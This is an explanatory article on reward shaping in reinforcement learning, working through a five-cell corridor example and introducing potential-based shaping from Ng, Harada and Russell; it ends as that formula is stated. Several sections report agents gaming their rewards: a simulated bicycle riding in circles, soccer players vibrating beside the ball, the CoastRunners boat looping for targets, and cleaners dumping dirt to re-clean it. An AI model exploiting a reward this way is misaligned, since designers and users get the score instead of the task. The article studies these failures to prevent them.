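# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning: why rewards should follow states rather than actions, and the potential-based solution

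## What is reward shaping, and why add rewards to a task?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In reward shaping, the designer adds rewards to the ones that define the task, so that the program gets some guidance before it first succeeds. For example, a program learning chess might receive a reward only for winning, and the designer could also reward it for capturing pieces. Practitioners do this often, and Gupta and colleagues (2022) write in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that most practical reinforcement learning algorithms need "copious amounts of reward engineering" before they solve hard tasks.

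A program may learn to collect the extra rewards and neglect the task, as a simulated bicycle rider and some simulated soccer players did. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best behavior. Their solution, potential-based shaping, bases the extra reward on the change in how promising the program's situation is. Understanding why this works, and where it stops working, requires a few concepts from reinforcement learning.

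### Agents, states and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a next state, and the agent receives a single number called the reward. The lecture *Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025) presents Richard Sutton and Michael Littman's "reward hypothesis", which says that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of these rewards. This holds by construction for a reinforcement learning agent, since only the reward marks one outcome as better than another, though people can doubt that it holds for all goals.

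In a simple example task, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells in a row, numbered 0 to 4. It starts in cell 0 and can move left or right, but a wall blocks it from moving left out of cell 0. When the agent enters cell 4, it receives a reward of 10 and the episode (one complete attempt) ends, so cell 4 is a terminal state. Every other move gives a reward of 0. Together, these rewards form the task reward, R, which defines what the designer wants.

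Most tasks also involve a preference for getting things done sooner. The discount factor, γ, expresses it: a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. The return is the sum of the rewards after this discounting:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

In the corridor, γ is 0.99. The direct route takes four moves and earns its only reward on the fourth, so its return is 10 × 0.99³ = 9.70. An agent that steps back once needs six moves and gets 10 × 0.99⁵ = 9.51. Without discounting (γ = 1), every route that reaches the goal would return 10, however long it took.

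A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. The return is "expected" because in some environments chance affects which state an action leads to. In the corridor, chance plays no part, and the optimal policy is to move right in every cell.

The value function, V, gives the expected return from a state when following a given policy. The Q-function, Q, gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. Their values for the optimal policy in the corridor are as follows.

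| Cell | V | Q of moving right | Q of moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.70 | 9.70 | 9.61 |
| 1 | 9.80 | 9.80 | 9.61 |
| 2 | 9.90 | 9.90 | 9.70 |
| 3 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.80 |

Cell 4 has a value of zero because no reward can follow once the episode is over. An agent that knew the Q-function could behave perfectly without any other knowledge by choosing the action with the larger value in each cell. The two values in a cell are close, though, because a wrong move in this task causes only a short delay.

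The formal name for a problem of this kind is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, define it as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a discount factor γ and a reward function R. "Markov" refers to a restriction: the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and the earlier history makes no difference. What happens when the agent moves right from cell 2 is the same whether it has just arrived or has paced up and down for an hour. The restriction makes it possible to write the optimal Q-function in terms of itself:

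Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ is the next state. The sum runs over all possible next states, and V(s′) is the largest Q of any action in s′. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Moving right from cell 2 earns no immediate reward and leads to cell 3, so it is worth 0 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.90.

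### Why a distant reward makes learning slow

We can easily fill in the table above because we can see the whole corridor, but the agent has to estimate Q from experience. It starts with no information about where its actions lead or which ones are rewarded. If all its estimates start at zero, they give it no basis for choosing between left and right, so it may as well choose at random.

An agent that chooses each move by tossing a coin has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching cell 4 in its first four moves. On average it needs 20 moves. If the goal is n cells away, the average is n(n + 1) moves, so a goal 100 cells away takes about 10,100. If the designer cuts each episode off after 1,000 moves, only about three episodes in a thousand contain any reward. The agent learns nothing from the rest about where the goal is. A task reward that is zero almost everywhere, like this one, is called a sparse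 reward.

The corridor is also easy because a wrong move sets the agent back only one cell. If every move to the left sent it back to cell 0, an agent moving at random would need 30 moves on average to reach a goal four cells away, and about two million to reach one 20 cells away. Many real tasks are more like this harder corridor. For example, a cyclist who makes one bad mistake falls and has to start again.

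Learning is still slow after the agent first reaches the goal. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent adjusts its estimate for each move towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of its best option in the next state. When the agent first enters cell 4, it therefore raises only its estimate for moving right from cell 3, because the moves from cells 0, 1 and 2 led to cells that still had no estimated value. If the agent then walked straight to the goal in every episode, the higher estimate would spread back one cell per episode.

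When a reward comes at the end of a long series of decisions, it is hard to tell which decisions led to it. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. Lu and colleagues give the example of a soccer player who receives credit or punishment only after someone scores. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, considers the problem perhaps the biggest challenge in the field. He points out that as the delay grows, the number of states and rewards that might matter can grow exponentially, and a reliable estimate may take exponentially more samples.

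The designer usually knows something that would help the agent. Anyone looking at the corridor can tell that cell 3 is a better place to be than cell 1, but the designer still has to get that knowledge into the agent. Laud argues that rewards are an attractive way to do this because every reinforcement learning algorithm already accepts them. A designer can therefore add a reward without changing the algorithm.

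### From Skinner's animals to robots

The word "shaping" comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who faced much the same problem with animals. A pigeon will take a very long time to bowl if the trainer feeds it only after it has done so. According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* (2001), Skinner and two of his students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, solved this problem in 1943 in a Minneapolis flour mill, where they taught a pigeon to knock a small wooden ball down a miniature alley. Skinner worked the feeder by hand. According to Pryor's *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping*, he rewarded the bird first for looking at the ball, then for touching it, then for pecking it harder.

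The term first appeared in print in 1951, when Skinner, in *How to Teach Animals*, compared the process to a sculptor's work on a lump of clay. His example for beginners is training a dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose. The trainer first makes a clicking noise and gives food for any movement, then only when the dog turns to the cupboard, then only when it comes nearer, and finally only for movements that bring its nose close to the handle. Psychologists call this rewarding successive approximations. Skinner also warned that a delay of even one second between the act and the reward destroys much of the effect, so he used the click, which the dog had learned to associate with food and which reached it faster than the food did.

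He put the time needed at five minutes or less. That was bolder than it sounds, since by Peterson's account he had probably never trained a dog this way when he wrote it. A writer for *LOOK* magazine turned up with a Dalmatian and asked him to make it run up a wall, which took 20 minutes. (Peterson adds that Skinner was lucky in the breed, because Dalmatians jump.)

Skinner's trainer keeps raising the standard, watching the dog and withdrawing each reward once it has served its purpose. Once the dog reliably faces the cupboard, for example, the trainer stops rewarding it for that, so the dog cannot keep collecting rewards by standing there and staring.

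When researchers brought the word "shaping" into machine learning, some of them changed the task and left the rewards alone. In *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985), Selfridge, Sutton and Barto simulated a cart with a pole hinged to it. Every fiftieth of a second the learning system pushed the cart left or right with a fixed force, and it received feedback only when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of its track. They counted how many times the system failed before it kept the pole up for 10,000 steps, a little over three minutes. On a two-meter track, a system starting from scratch failed more than 250 times on average. Another system, which learned first on a 4.8-meter track and then on tracks of four, three and finally two meters, failed only 82 times over the whole series.

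Practicing on a different pole first did not always reduce the total number of failures. For a pole two-thirds the length and mass, practice on the full-sized pole first cut the total from 119 failures to 73. For a pole ten times as heavy, it saved nothing. The system failed 68 times on the light pole and another 20 on the heavy one, while a system that started with the heavy pole failed 86 times. Someone who already has a system trained on the light pole still benefits, since it needs only the 20 further failures.

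Selfridge and colleagues attributed part of the difficulty to feedback that registers only failure or no failure. A system cannot tell from such a signal whether it is improving, so they wanted something more continuous. In the following decade, researchers provided this by adding rewards. Lu and colleagues cite Gullapalli and Barto, who in 1992 applied shaping to a robot that had to press keys on a keyboard. In *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (1994), Mataric studied mobile robots that learned to forage. Her method included "progress estimators", functions that gave a robot positive or negative reinforcement according to its measurable progress towards a particular goal, so that it received feedback before achieving the goal.

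In *Robot shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) used "shaping" more broadly, to mean the whole process of training a robot by reinforcement. They reported the best results when both the robot's architecture and the training strategy matched the structure of the behavior to be learned. In *Crawling Towards the Light*, a review of their later book, Shalizi notes that they borrowed "shaping" and the vocabulary of reinforcement from Skinner, and that they wanted to avoid explicit programming.

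### The shaping reward

The word "shaping" covers several different practices. Skinner changed the rewards as the animal improved. The closest counterpart in machine learning is a reward that varies with the agent's experience, such as the "dynamic shaping" that Laud and DeJong (2002) tried on a simulated walking machine in *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Selfridge and colleagues instead made the task easier at first, as did Randløv (2000) in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*. A third practice is to choose an additional reward function in advance, add it to the task reward and leave it there throughout training. This third practice is the main subject here, and "reward shaping" refers to it unless otherwise noted.

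Keeping the extra reward fixed is practical because training can take millions of steps, too many for a person to keep adjusting the reward by hand. Parr (2024), in his lecture slides *Shaping*, remarks that constantly adjusting rewards may be practical and even satisfying with a pet or a child, but that it is unclear whether anyone should want to do this with a robot or an algorithm. A fixed reward also makes the mathematics tractable, because the designer has two well-defined problems, the original and the altered one, and can ask whether they have the same solution.

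The formal definition is short. A shaping reward, F, assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state, just as the task reward does. The agent trains on the shaped reward, which is the sum of the two:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′)

The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. As Laud observes, the result is another Markov decision process, so any ordinary algorithm can run on it as if it were a separate problem.

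In the corridor, a designer might set F to 1 for every move to the right and 0 for every move to the left. An agent choosing at random then receives its first reward after two moves on average instead of 20, so it has evidence in favor of moving right long before it reaches cell 4. The direct route now returns 13.64, with 9.70 from the task and 3.94 from the shaping reward.

According to Parr, a designer wants the shaped problem to be easier to solve than the original and to have the same optimal policy. Rewarding moves to the right fails the second requirement, even though the original optimal policy is to move right. The agent now maximizes R + F, and the direct route is no longer optimal.

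## How did the simulated bicycle and soccer players go wrong?

In the corridor, an agent that gets a shaping reward of 1 for every move to the right can collect more total reward by stepping back once than by going straight to the goal. Suppose it moves into cell 1, returns to cell 0 and then walks to the goal. The delay reduces its task reward by 0.19, but it makes five moves to the right instead of four, which raises its shaping reward by 0.92. Each further detour also increases the total, so the agent collects the most reward by never reaching the goal.

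| Route | From the task | From shaping | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to cell 4 | 9.70 | 3.94 | 13.64 |
| One step back, then to cell 4 | 9.51 | 4.86 | 14.37 |
| Back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever | 0 | 50.25 | 50.25 |
| To cell 3, then back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever | 0 | 51.24 | 51.24 |

The last route is the optimal policy for the shaped reward. An agent that has learned perfectly walks to the cell next to the goal, turns around, and repeats this forever.

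A loop of this kind is a reward cycle, in which the agent returns to an earlier state with a net gain in shaping reward. In the corridor, the agent gains 1 by going from cell 0 to cell 1 and back, even though it ends where it started. Because the environment is Markov, the agent's situation is the same each time it returns to cell 0, so if the loop was worth making the first time, it is worth repeating.

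A smaller shaping reward can stop the agent from looping. In cell 3, the agent can enter cell 4 for 10 plus one last shaping reward, or it can turn back and loop forever, which is worth about 50 times the shaping reward. It finishes the task only if each move to the right earns less than about 0.205. This limit depends on the discount factor, and with γ = 0.999 it drops to about 0.02. Without discounting, any positive shaping reward is too large, because the agent can repeat the loop until it has earned more than the reward for finishing.

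A lecture on the paper by Ng and colleagues illustrates the undiscounted case with a row of four states followed by a goal with a reward of 100. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for moving forward. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so the agent can earn more by repeating this loop enough times than by reaching the goal. A bonus below 2 would have been safe here, because it would not offset the −2 from the loop's two moves.

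### The bicycle that rode in circles

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered a reward cycle in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent also had to learn to balance, since it could not steer towards the goal without balancing.

They had already trained an agent just to balance, as Randløv (1998) described in a Danish physics magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each step the agent received five numbers: the bicycle's tilt, the speed and acceleration of the tilt, the angle of the handlebars and how fast they were turning. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. The simulated bicycle had a vertical front fork, which made the equations easier to derive but the bicycle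 harder to ride.

The agent's only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. Randløv saw a great practical advantage in such sparse feedback, because the trainer doesn't need to know how to ride a bicycle and only needs to specify which states are good and which to avoid.

This was enough for balancing. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered only seven meters. On average, each of 40 agents fell about 500 times before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds (nearly 17 minutes), when Randløv and her colleagues stopped the training.

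For the combined task, Randløv and Alstrøm gave the agent nine possible actions and added noise to the simulation. They used Sarsa(λ), an algorithm related to Q-learning that adjusts its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one available.

The λ refers to a way of spreading credit over earlier actions. Each time the agent takes an action in a state, the algorithm raises a number for that pair, called an eligibility trace, which then decays with each step. When a reward or punishment arrives, the algorithm adjusts recent estimates in proportion to their traces. If the bicycle falls, the last few movements get most of the blame. According to Randløv, researchers typically choose a decay that halves a trace in about 35 steps. In the corridor, traces would let the agent raise its estimates for every move on its way to cell 4 the first time it got there,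 instead of for one cell per episode.

However, traces do not help an agent that never reaches the goal. The target was 1,000 meters from the start, according to Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues, who later trained their own controller for a bicycle model. A beginner that falls within seven meters has no realistic chance of reaching that target by luck. But it falls all the time, so it can learn plenty from the punishment for falling.

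Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal, but in their first experiments they did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. They explained, "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in the lecture on the paper by Ng and colleagues).

A circle with a radius of 20 meters is about 126 meters around, and one with a radius of 50 meters is about 314. If the goal is far away, a bicycle riding such a circle points more or less towards it for half of each lap and away from it for the other half. The agent was rewarded while heading towards the goal and not penalized while heading away, so it gained reward on every lap while returning to the same place, as in the corridor loop.

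Discounting probably made riding in circles even more attractive. Randløv and Alstrøm used a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces a reward 1,000 steps away to about 0.004% of its value. A 1,000-meter ride takes more than 1,000 steps if the bicycle covers less than a meter per step, which seems a safe assumption because it has to correct its balance constantly. At the start, any reward for arriving would therefore have counted for almost nothing compared with the reward for heading in the right direction.

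The fault was in the reward, not the learning algorithm. The agent had found a way to collect the reward its designers offered, and a better algorithm or longer training might only have made it circle more reliably.

The obvious fix is to penalize the agent for moving away from the goal. If each move to the left in the corridor carries a penalty of 1, the two halves of the loop cancel almost exactly, and going back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever returns only 0.50, compared with 13.64 for the direct route. But if the penalty is only 0.5, the same loop returns about 25, and the agent still has no reason to finish.

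Randløv and Alstrøm's agent did eventually reach the goal. According to Weyrer and colleagues, it used one neural network to keep the bicycle upright and another to steer it to the target 1,000 meters away.

### The soccer players that stayed by the ball

The soccer story has a less certain origin. Ng and colleagues report that David Andre and Astro Teller trained simulated players with a reward for touching the ball. Possession matters in soccer, so the reward looked sensible. The players learned to stay beside the ball and "vibrate", touching it as often as they could.

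*Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) does not mention this anecdote. The paper describes a team that Andre and Teller entered in the 1998 RoboCup simulator competition, where programs play soccer against each other. The anecdote may concern an early attempt at the same project, but the paper neither confirms this nor rules it out. It does describe how they scored their players, and parts of that scoring would have made vibrating a poor strategy.

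Both the bicycle and the soccer players were simulated, though people often retell the stories as if they were about physical robots. Andre and Teller created Darwin United with genetic programming, not reinforcement learning. Genetic programming works rather like selective breeding. The computer starts with a population of programs, tests each one to give it a numerical score, called fitness, and makes new programs from those that score well, either by exchanging pieces of code between two programs or by replacing a piece with new random code. The population can improve without any program learning during a game.

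Each Darwin United team had 11 programs, one per player, and eight subroutines that all the players shared. Every tenth of a second, a player's program chose whether to turn, run or kick. Evolution was very slow to find reliable ways of running to the ball and kicking it, so Andre and Teller spent about two hours writing simple starting versions of these skills, which evolution could then change.

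They also faced sparse rewards. In an earlier version of the paper, Andre and Teller call scoring even one goal "a needle in a haystack search problem". If fitness depended only on goals, almost every team in the first generations would have scored zero, and selection could not have favored the better teams among them.

Part of their solution was to start with easier games. A team first had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds. Next it faced "kicking posts", players that stood still and kicked the ball away whenever it came close. A team that scored against them played the 1997 champions from Humboldt University, and a team that scored against the champions could play three games against other successful teams. A team that failed at any stage received the worst possible score for the games it missed. Selfridge and colleagues took a similar approach when they began with a longer track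 for the cart and pole.

The other part was a list of lesser achievements that counted towards fitness. Lower scores were better, as in golf.

| Item | How a player could improve its score | Range of the item |
|---|---|---|
| Getting near the ball | Move, and see the ball from closer than at the start | 0.001 |
| Kicking the ball | Kick it when it is within reach | 0.01 |
| Sides | Have the ball spend more time in the opponents' half | 0.1 |
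| Being "alive" | Turn at least once and run forward at least once | 1 |
| Scoring | One point off for each goal by the team, up to 10 | 10 |
| Result | 10 points for a win, 30 for a tie, 40 for a loss | 30 |

Andre and Teller chose these scales so that each item would outweigh all the lesser ones combined. A player could gain at most 0.01 by improving its kicking score, while a single goal was worth 1. They wrote that once a team could score regularly, none of the other items had "any appreciable effect on fitness".

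The ranking was less strict lower down, because some of the items vary continuously. The whole range of the kicking score was equal to as much as a tenth of the range for sides, so a team could let the ball drift slightly towards its own goal and make up the loss by kicking more. This small distortion would have stopped mattering once teams began to score goals.

The individual items also had limits. The score for getting near the ball depended on how close the player had come, relative to its starting distance, so a player that approached, retreated and came back to the same distance gained nothing from the second approach. The bicycle agent, by contrast, could earn the reward for heading towards the goal on every lap.

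The earlier version of the paper describes two safeguards specific to kicking. The score could not fall below zero, however often the player kicked. A kick helped only if the player saw the ball roll a minimum distance, just out of kicking range, so a player that stood over the ball and tapped it would have gained nothing. This second condition looks very much like a response to players that vibrated, though Andre and Teller do not give a reason for it.

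Without such limits, a fitness score that counts touches has the same fault as the reward in the corridor. A player can raise its score by touching the ball repeatedly without moving it. Selection then favors the programs that touch the ball most often, whether or not they score goals.

Under this ranking, a population could still have filled up with players that were good at kicking and bad at everything else. Among teams that had never scored, the lesser items decided which ones had descendants, as Andre and Teller intended. The ranking only ensured that a team that started to score would rank above those that had not.

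Darwin United did respectably at the competition. Andre and Teller report one win, one loss and one tie, with 17 teams placed above theirs. The tie was against the team that won their initial group. Andre and Teller credit it to an offside trap that no human had programmed, which had evolved in games against the 1997 champions.

### The boat that never finished the race

A later example comes from *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, a 2016 post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI about an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Human players generally try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned from the points. It found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Its boat caught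 fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the course, yet it scored on average about 20 percent more than human players. Strictly speaking, this was not reward shaping, because the researchers had not added the points to a separate reward for finishing. The points were the agent's only reward, so it would have had no reason to finish the race even if the reward for each target had been small.

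## Why pay for changes of state rather than for actions?

In both the bicycle experiment and the corridor, the designers rewarded a kind of action and did not penalize undoing it. A shaping reward should instead equal how much better the new state is than the old one, whichever action led there. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to extra rewards that do not have this form.

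To apply the rule, the designer gives every state a number for how promising it looks. This number is the state's potential, Φ. Without discounting, the shaping reward is the difference between two potentials:

F(s, a, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The action a does not appear on the right-hand side. In the corridor, the cell number is a natural choice of potential. Moving right then gives a reward of 1, moving left gives −1, and bumping into the wall gives 0 because the agent stays in cell 0.

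Leaving the action out of the reward is useful because the designer may be wrong about which actions are good. Suppose the wall next to cell 0 has a door that the designer doesn't know about, and moving left through it takes the agent straight to cell 4. Moving left first is now optimal, with a return of 10 compared with 9.70 for the long way. If the designer subtracts 1 from the reward for every move to the left, the door returns only 9, and the optimal policy is to take the long way. If the designer instead adds the rise in cell number to the reward, going through the door adds 4. The door then returns 14 and the long way 13.64, so the door is still better.

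Knox raises this problem in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* with a grid of cells and a goal. A penalty of 1 for every action that does not lead towards the goal gives the agent no way to gain reward by going in circles, but it changes the agent's task to avoiding the actions that the designer considers bad. Knox asks what happens if someone moves the goal, or if the designer was wrong about which actions lead to it.

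### Every loop must sum to zero

The rule follows from what happens when an agent undoes a step. Suppose there is no discounting and a step from state A to state B earns a shaping reward of x. If the penalty for stepping back is less than x, the agent gains reward on every round trip and can repeat it forever. The penalty must therefore be at least x.

The penalty for undoing a step should not be larger than the step's reward x either, so it must equal x. Some tasks require the agent to go in circles. If a robot earns 5 each time it carries the mail around a building and returns to its starting point, but the shaping rewards on that circuit sum to −6, the robot does better by standing still.

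The same reasoning applies to longer loops. Parr gives the condition for the undiscounted case: for any series of moves that leads from a state s₁ back to s₁,

F(s₁, a₁, s₂) + F(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … + F(sₙ, aₙ, s₁) = 0

Differences in potential always satisfy this condition. An agent that visits cells 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 earns (2 − 1) + (3 − 2) + (2 − 3) + (1 − 2) = 0. It gains a cell's number when it arrives and loses the same number when it leaves, so the cells in between cancel. If the agent ends in a different state from the one it started in, the total is the potential of the last state minus that of the first. Every completed episode in the corridor runs from cell 0 to cell 4, so the shaping rewards add 4 to each one and give the agent no reason to prefer one completed route to another.

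The converse also holds, at least where the agent can get from any state to any other. If all loops sum to zero, we can assign 0 to one state and assign every other state the total shaping reward that the agent collects on its way there from that first state. This total doesn't depend on the route, because any two routes to a state form loops when combined with the same way back, and both loops sum to zero. Each step therefore earns the number of the state it enters minus the number of the state it leaves. Two actions that lead from A to B must earn the same reward, so the formula doesn't depend on the action.

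Height on a hill has the same property. A hiker who climbs from a hut at 1,000 meters to a summit at 1,500 meters gains 500 meters by any path, and when she returns to the hut, her net gain is zero. The work gravity does on her depends only on her change in height, so it also sums to zero over the round trip. Physicists call such a force conservative, and they call the associated quantity, which depends only on position, potential energy. Friction is not conservative, because it dissipates energy in both directions.

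No hill matches the reward of 1 for moving right in the corridor, because cell 1 would have to be one meter higher than cell 0 when the agent moves right and level with it when the agent moves back.

Discounting makes later rewards count for slightly less, so an agent that gains 1 in the first half of a loop and loses 1 in the second still ends with a small net gain. Potential-based shaping removes this gain by multiplying the new state's potential by the discount factor γ.

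### The advice in the textbooks

Russell gave related advice four years before his paper with Ng and Harada, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995). They warn in a footnote that people who set performance measures often get what they ask for. If a cleaning agent is scored on how much dirt it cleans up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly remove it, so the designer should instead measure how clean the floor is.

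In a later edition, the chapter *Intelligent Agents* describes a vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. The chapter's general rule is to design performance measures according to "what one actually wants in the environment", rather than "how one thinks the agent should behave".

Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2022) raise the possibility of keeping the reward for cleaning and adding a large penalty for dumping dirt. This would stop the vacuum cleaner in the later edition, but not the agent in the footnote, which carries dirt in from outside, unless the designer thought of that trick too. A reward based on how clean the floor is covers both tricks, along with any others that leave the floor dirty.

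The footnote also mentions the drawback that it's harder to determine how clean a floor is than to weigh the dirt. This is probably one reason people reward actions. The designer of a simulation has less reason to do so, since the program already keeps track of the state.

Sutton and Barto, who wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, give much the same advice. According to Knox, they add that knowledge about effective behavior is better put in the agent's initial policy or initial value function. *Goals and Rewards*, a set of online notes, advises against rewarding captures in chess, because the program might pursue them at the expense of winning.

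This advice concerns the task reward, and designers who followed it strictly would not shape rewards at all. Knox more or less concludes this, writing "in general, don't shape rewards". The rule about differences is more permissive. It allows a designer to reward the agent for getting closer to the goal, provided that the agent loses that reward when it retreats.

Brian Christian brought the idea to general readers in his book *The Alignment Problem* (2020). In *#92* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he referred to theoretical work by Russell and others in the 1990s and said that a designer needs to reward "states of the environment, not actions of the agent".

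Christian illustrates the point with a story about Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Princeton. Goodreads' *The Alignment Problem Quotes* reproduces the passage from the book. Griffiths praised his young daughter, who liked cleaning, for sweeping some chips off the floor with her little brush and pan. She smiled, dumped the chips back onto the floor and swept them up again to get more praise. Christian said on the podcast that Griffiths should have praised how clean the floor was rather than the sweeping.

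### Why rewarding a good state can also fail

Praising the clean floor might not have helped. If Griffiths praised the floor every time it became clean, his daughter could still dump out the chips and sweep them up for more praise. To remove that incentive, he would have to be as disappointed when the chips landed on the floor as he was pleased when she swept them up.

Christian makes this point about the bicycle, saying that the designer should "symmetrically subtract points for going away from the destination". But he then describes this as rewarding the agent's position, and a designer who took that literally would run into trouble.

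Suppose the agent in the corridor receives a reward equal to a cell's number each time it enters that cell. Cell 4 gives the largest reward, which seems to encourage the agent to go there. The table compares this reward with the two earlier ones for an agent that starts in cell 2 and either goes straight to the goal or moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever.

| Extra reward | Return from going to cell 4 | Return from going back and forth |
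|---|---|---|
| None | 9.90 | 0 |
| 1 for each move to the right | 11.89 | 50.25 |
| The cell number on each arrival | 16.86 | 250.25 |
| The change in cell number | 11.89 | 0.50 |

Rewarding the state is worse than rewarding the action. The agent alternates between rewards of 3 and 2 forever, whereas moving to cell 4 gives one large reward and ends the episode. Only rewarding the change in cell number makes reaching the goal the better option.

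The designer could instead reward the agent only the first time it enters each cell. This would remove the loop, but the reward would depend on which cells the agent had already visited. The environment would no longer be Markov unless each state also included that history, and the agent would then have many more states to learn about.

*Intelligent Agents* suggests giving a vacuum cleaner one point for each clean square at each time step. This rewards the agent for remaining in a good state, which works because the owner wants the floor to stay clean. The same kind of reward fails for cell 3, which is valuable only because it is next to cell 4. An agent can stay near cell 4 forever without achieving anything.

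*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies the general problem of confusing means with ends. In its example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that mistakes the second case for the first will cook her more vegetables, when she would rather have a healthier ice cream.

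Rewarding the means can do serious harm, even though it encourages the agent to go through the stages that a person would go through. Marklund and colleagues show this in an environment with only three states. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state, where it receives no reward and has a small chance at each step of moving to an intermediate state. There it receives a reward of −1 per step and can either stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the ordinary state.

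Suppose the chance of moving on is 1 in 100 and the goal gives a reward of 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer, knowing that the intermediate state leads to the goal, gives a reward of 5 for each step spent there instead of −1. A full round now earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Under the original reward, it averages −1 per step, the worst average possible.

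Marklund and colleagues prove that, however slightly the designer's reward is mixed with the value function, the agent gets stuck if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of moving on is small enough. The proof covers only this example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely visit the states with high rewards and can easily remain in states that merely lead to them. In the corridor, too, the agent can enter cell 4 only once per episode but can return to cell 3 any number of times.

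Rewarding changes of state fixes the three-state example. Let the potentials be 0 for the ordinary state, 5 for the intermediate state and 10 for the goal. The agent gains 5 on entering the intermediate state and another 5 on entering the goal, then loses 10 when it returns to the ordinary state. It gets nothing extra for waiting in the intermediate state, so it still loses 1 per step there, and it still earns 0.97 per step over a full round.

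A designer can also reward the means unintentionally. In a common method of learning rewards from human feedback, a person compares two short stretches of behavior, and the algorithm infers a reward function from many such comparisons. The person may well prefer the stretch that ends in a more promising state, even if nothing good has happened yet, but the algorithm treats the choice as reflecting only rewards already received. Marklund and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons between single moves from the same state, the inferred reward can equal the value function plus a constant. An agent trained on that reward would earn the full value of a promising state on every visit, much as the corridor agent earned the cell number.

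### When an action matters in itself

A rule that ignores actions can still account for fuel use, wear and injury, because these change the state. A car uses fuel whichever way it drives, so it has less when it returns to where it started.

Such costs belong in the task reward, R, which can depend on the action as well as the states. Only the shaping reward has to satisfy the condition on loops. The examples in *Intelligent Agents* follow this division. The vacuum cleaner's performance measure may penalize electricity use and noise, and an automated taxi's should account for fuel, wear and tear, traffic violations and passenger comfort.

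These costs are like friction on the hill, since the agent incurs them in both directions. They can also change the optimal policy, and they should. Suppose the agent in the corridor uses no fuel when it stands still but 3 units on each move. The discounted fuel cost of the direct route to cell 4 is now 11.82, which exceeds the discounted reward of 9.70. The best policy is therefore to stay in cell 0, as a designer who cares that much about fuel should want.

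*Intelligent Agents* gives a similar example. A simple vacuum cleaner looks after two squares. It cleans the square it is on if that square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other. If clean squares stay clean and there is no penalty for moving, no agent can do better on average. But if the vacuum cleaner loses a point for each move, it keeps losing points by going back and forth between two clean squares, while a better agent would stop.

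To decide whether a term belongs in the task reward or the shaping reward, a designer can ask whether it would still matter if the agent had already mastered the task. An expert driver should still save fuel, so fuel belongs in the task reward. An expert doesn't need a reward for moving right in the corridor, so that reward is only a hint. Knox recommends writing the task reward first, then adding the shaping reward as a separate function if it's needed. The designer can then plot each return during training. If the shaped return is rising while the task return is not, something has gone wrong.

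A designer who puts a penalty in the task reward must still choose its size. Knox describes a car that gets a reward of 1 for each of four stretches of progress and then loses 1 for crashing. Its total is 3, while a car that stays parked gets 0, so the reward function ranks the drive that ends in a crash above staying parked. Potential-based shaping would not correct this, because it preserves the best policy under the task reward even when the penalties are badly chosen.

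## How does potential-based shaping work, and why does it leave the best policy unchanged?

In potential-based shaping, the agent receives the potential of the state it enters, multiplied by the discount factor, and gives up the potential of the state it leaves:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

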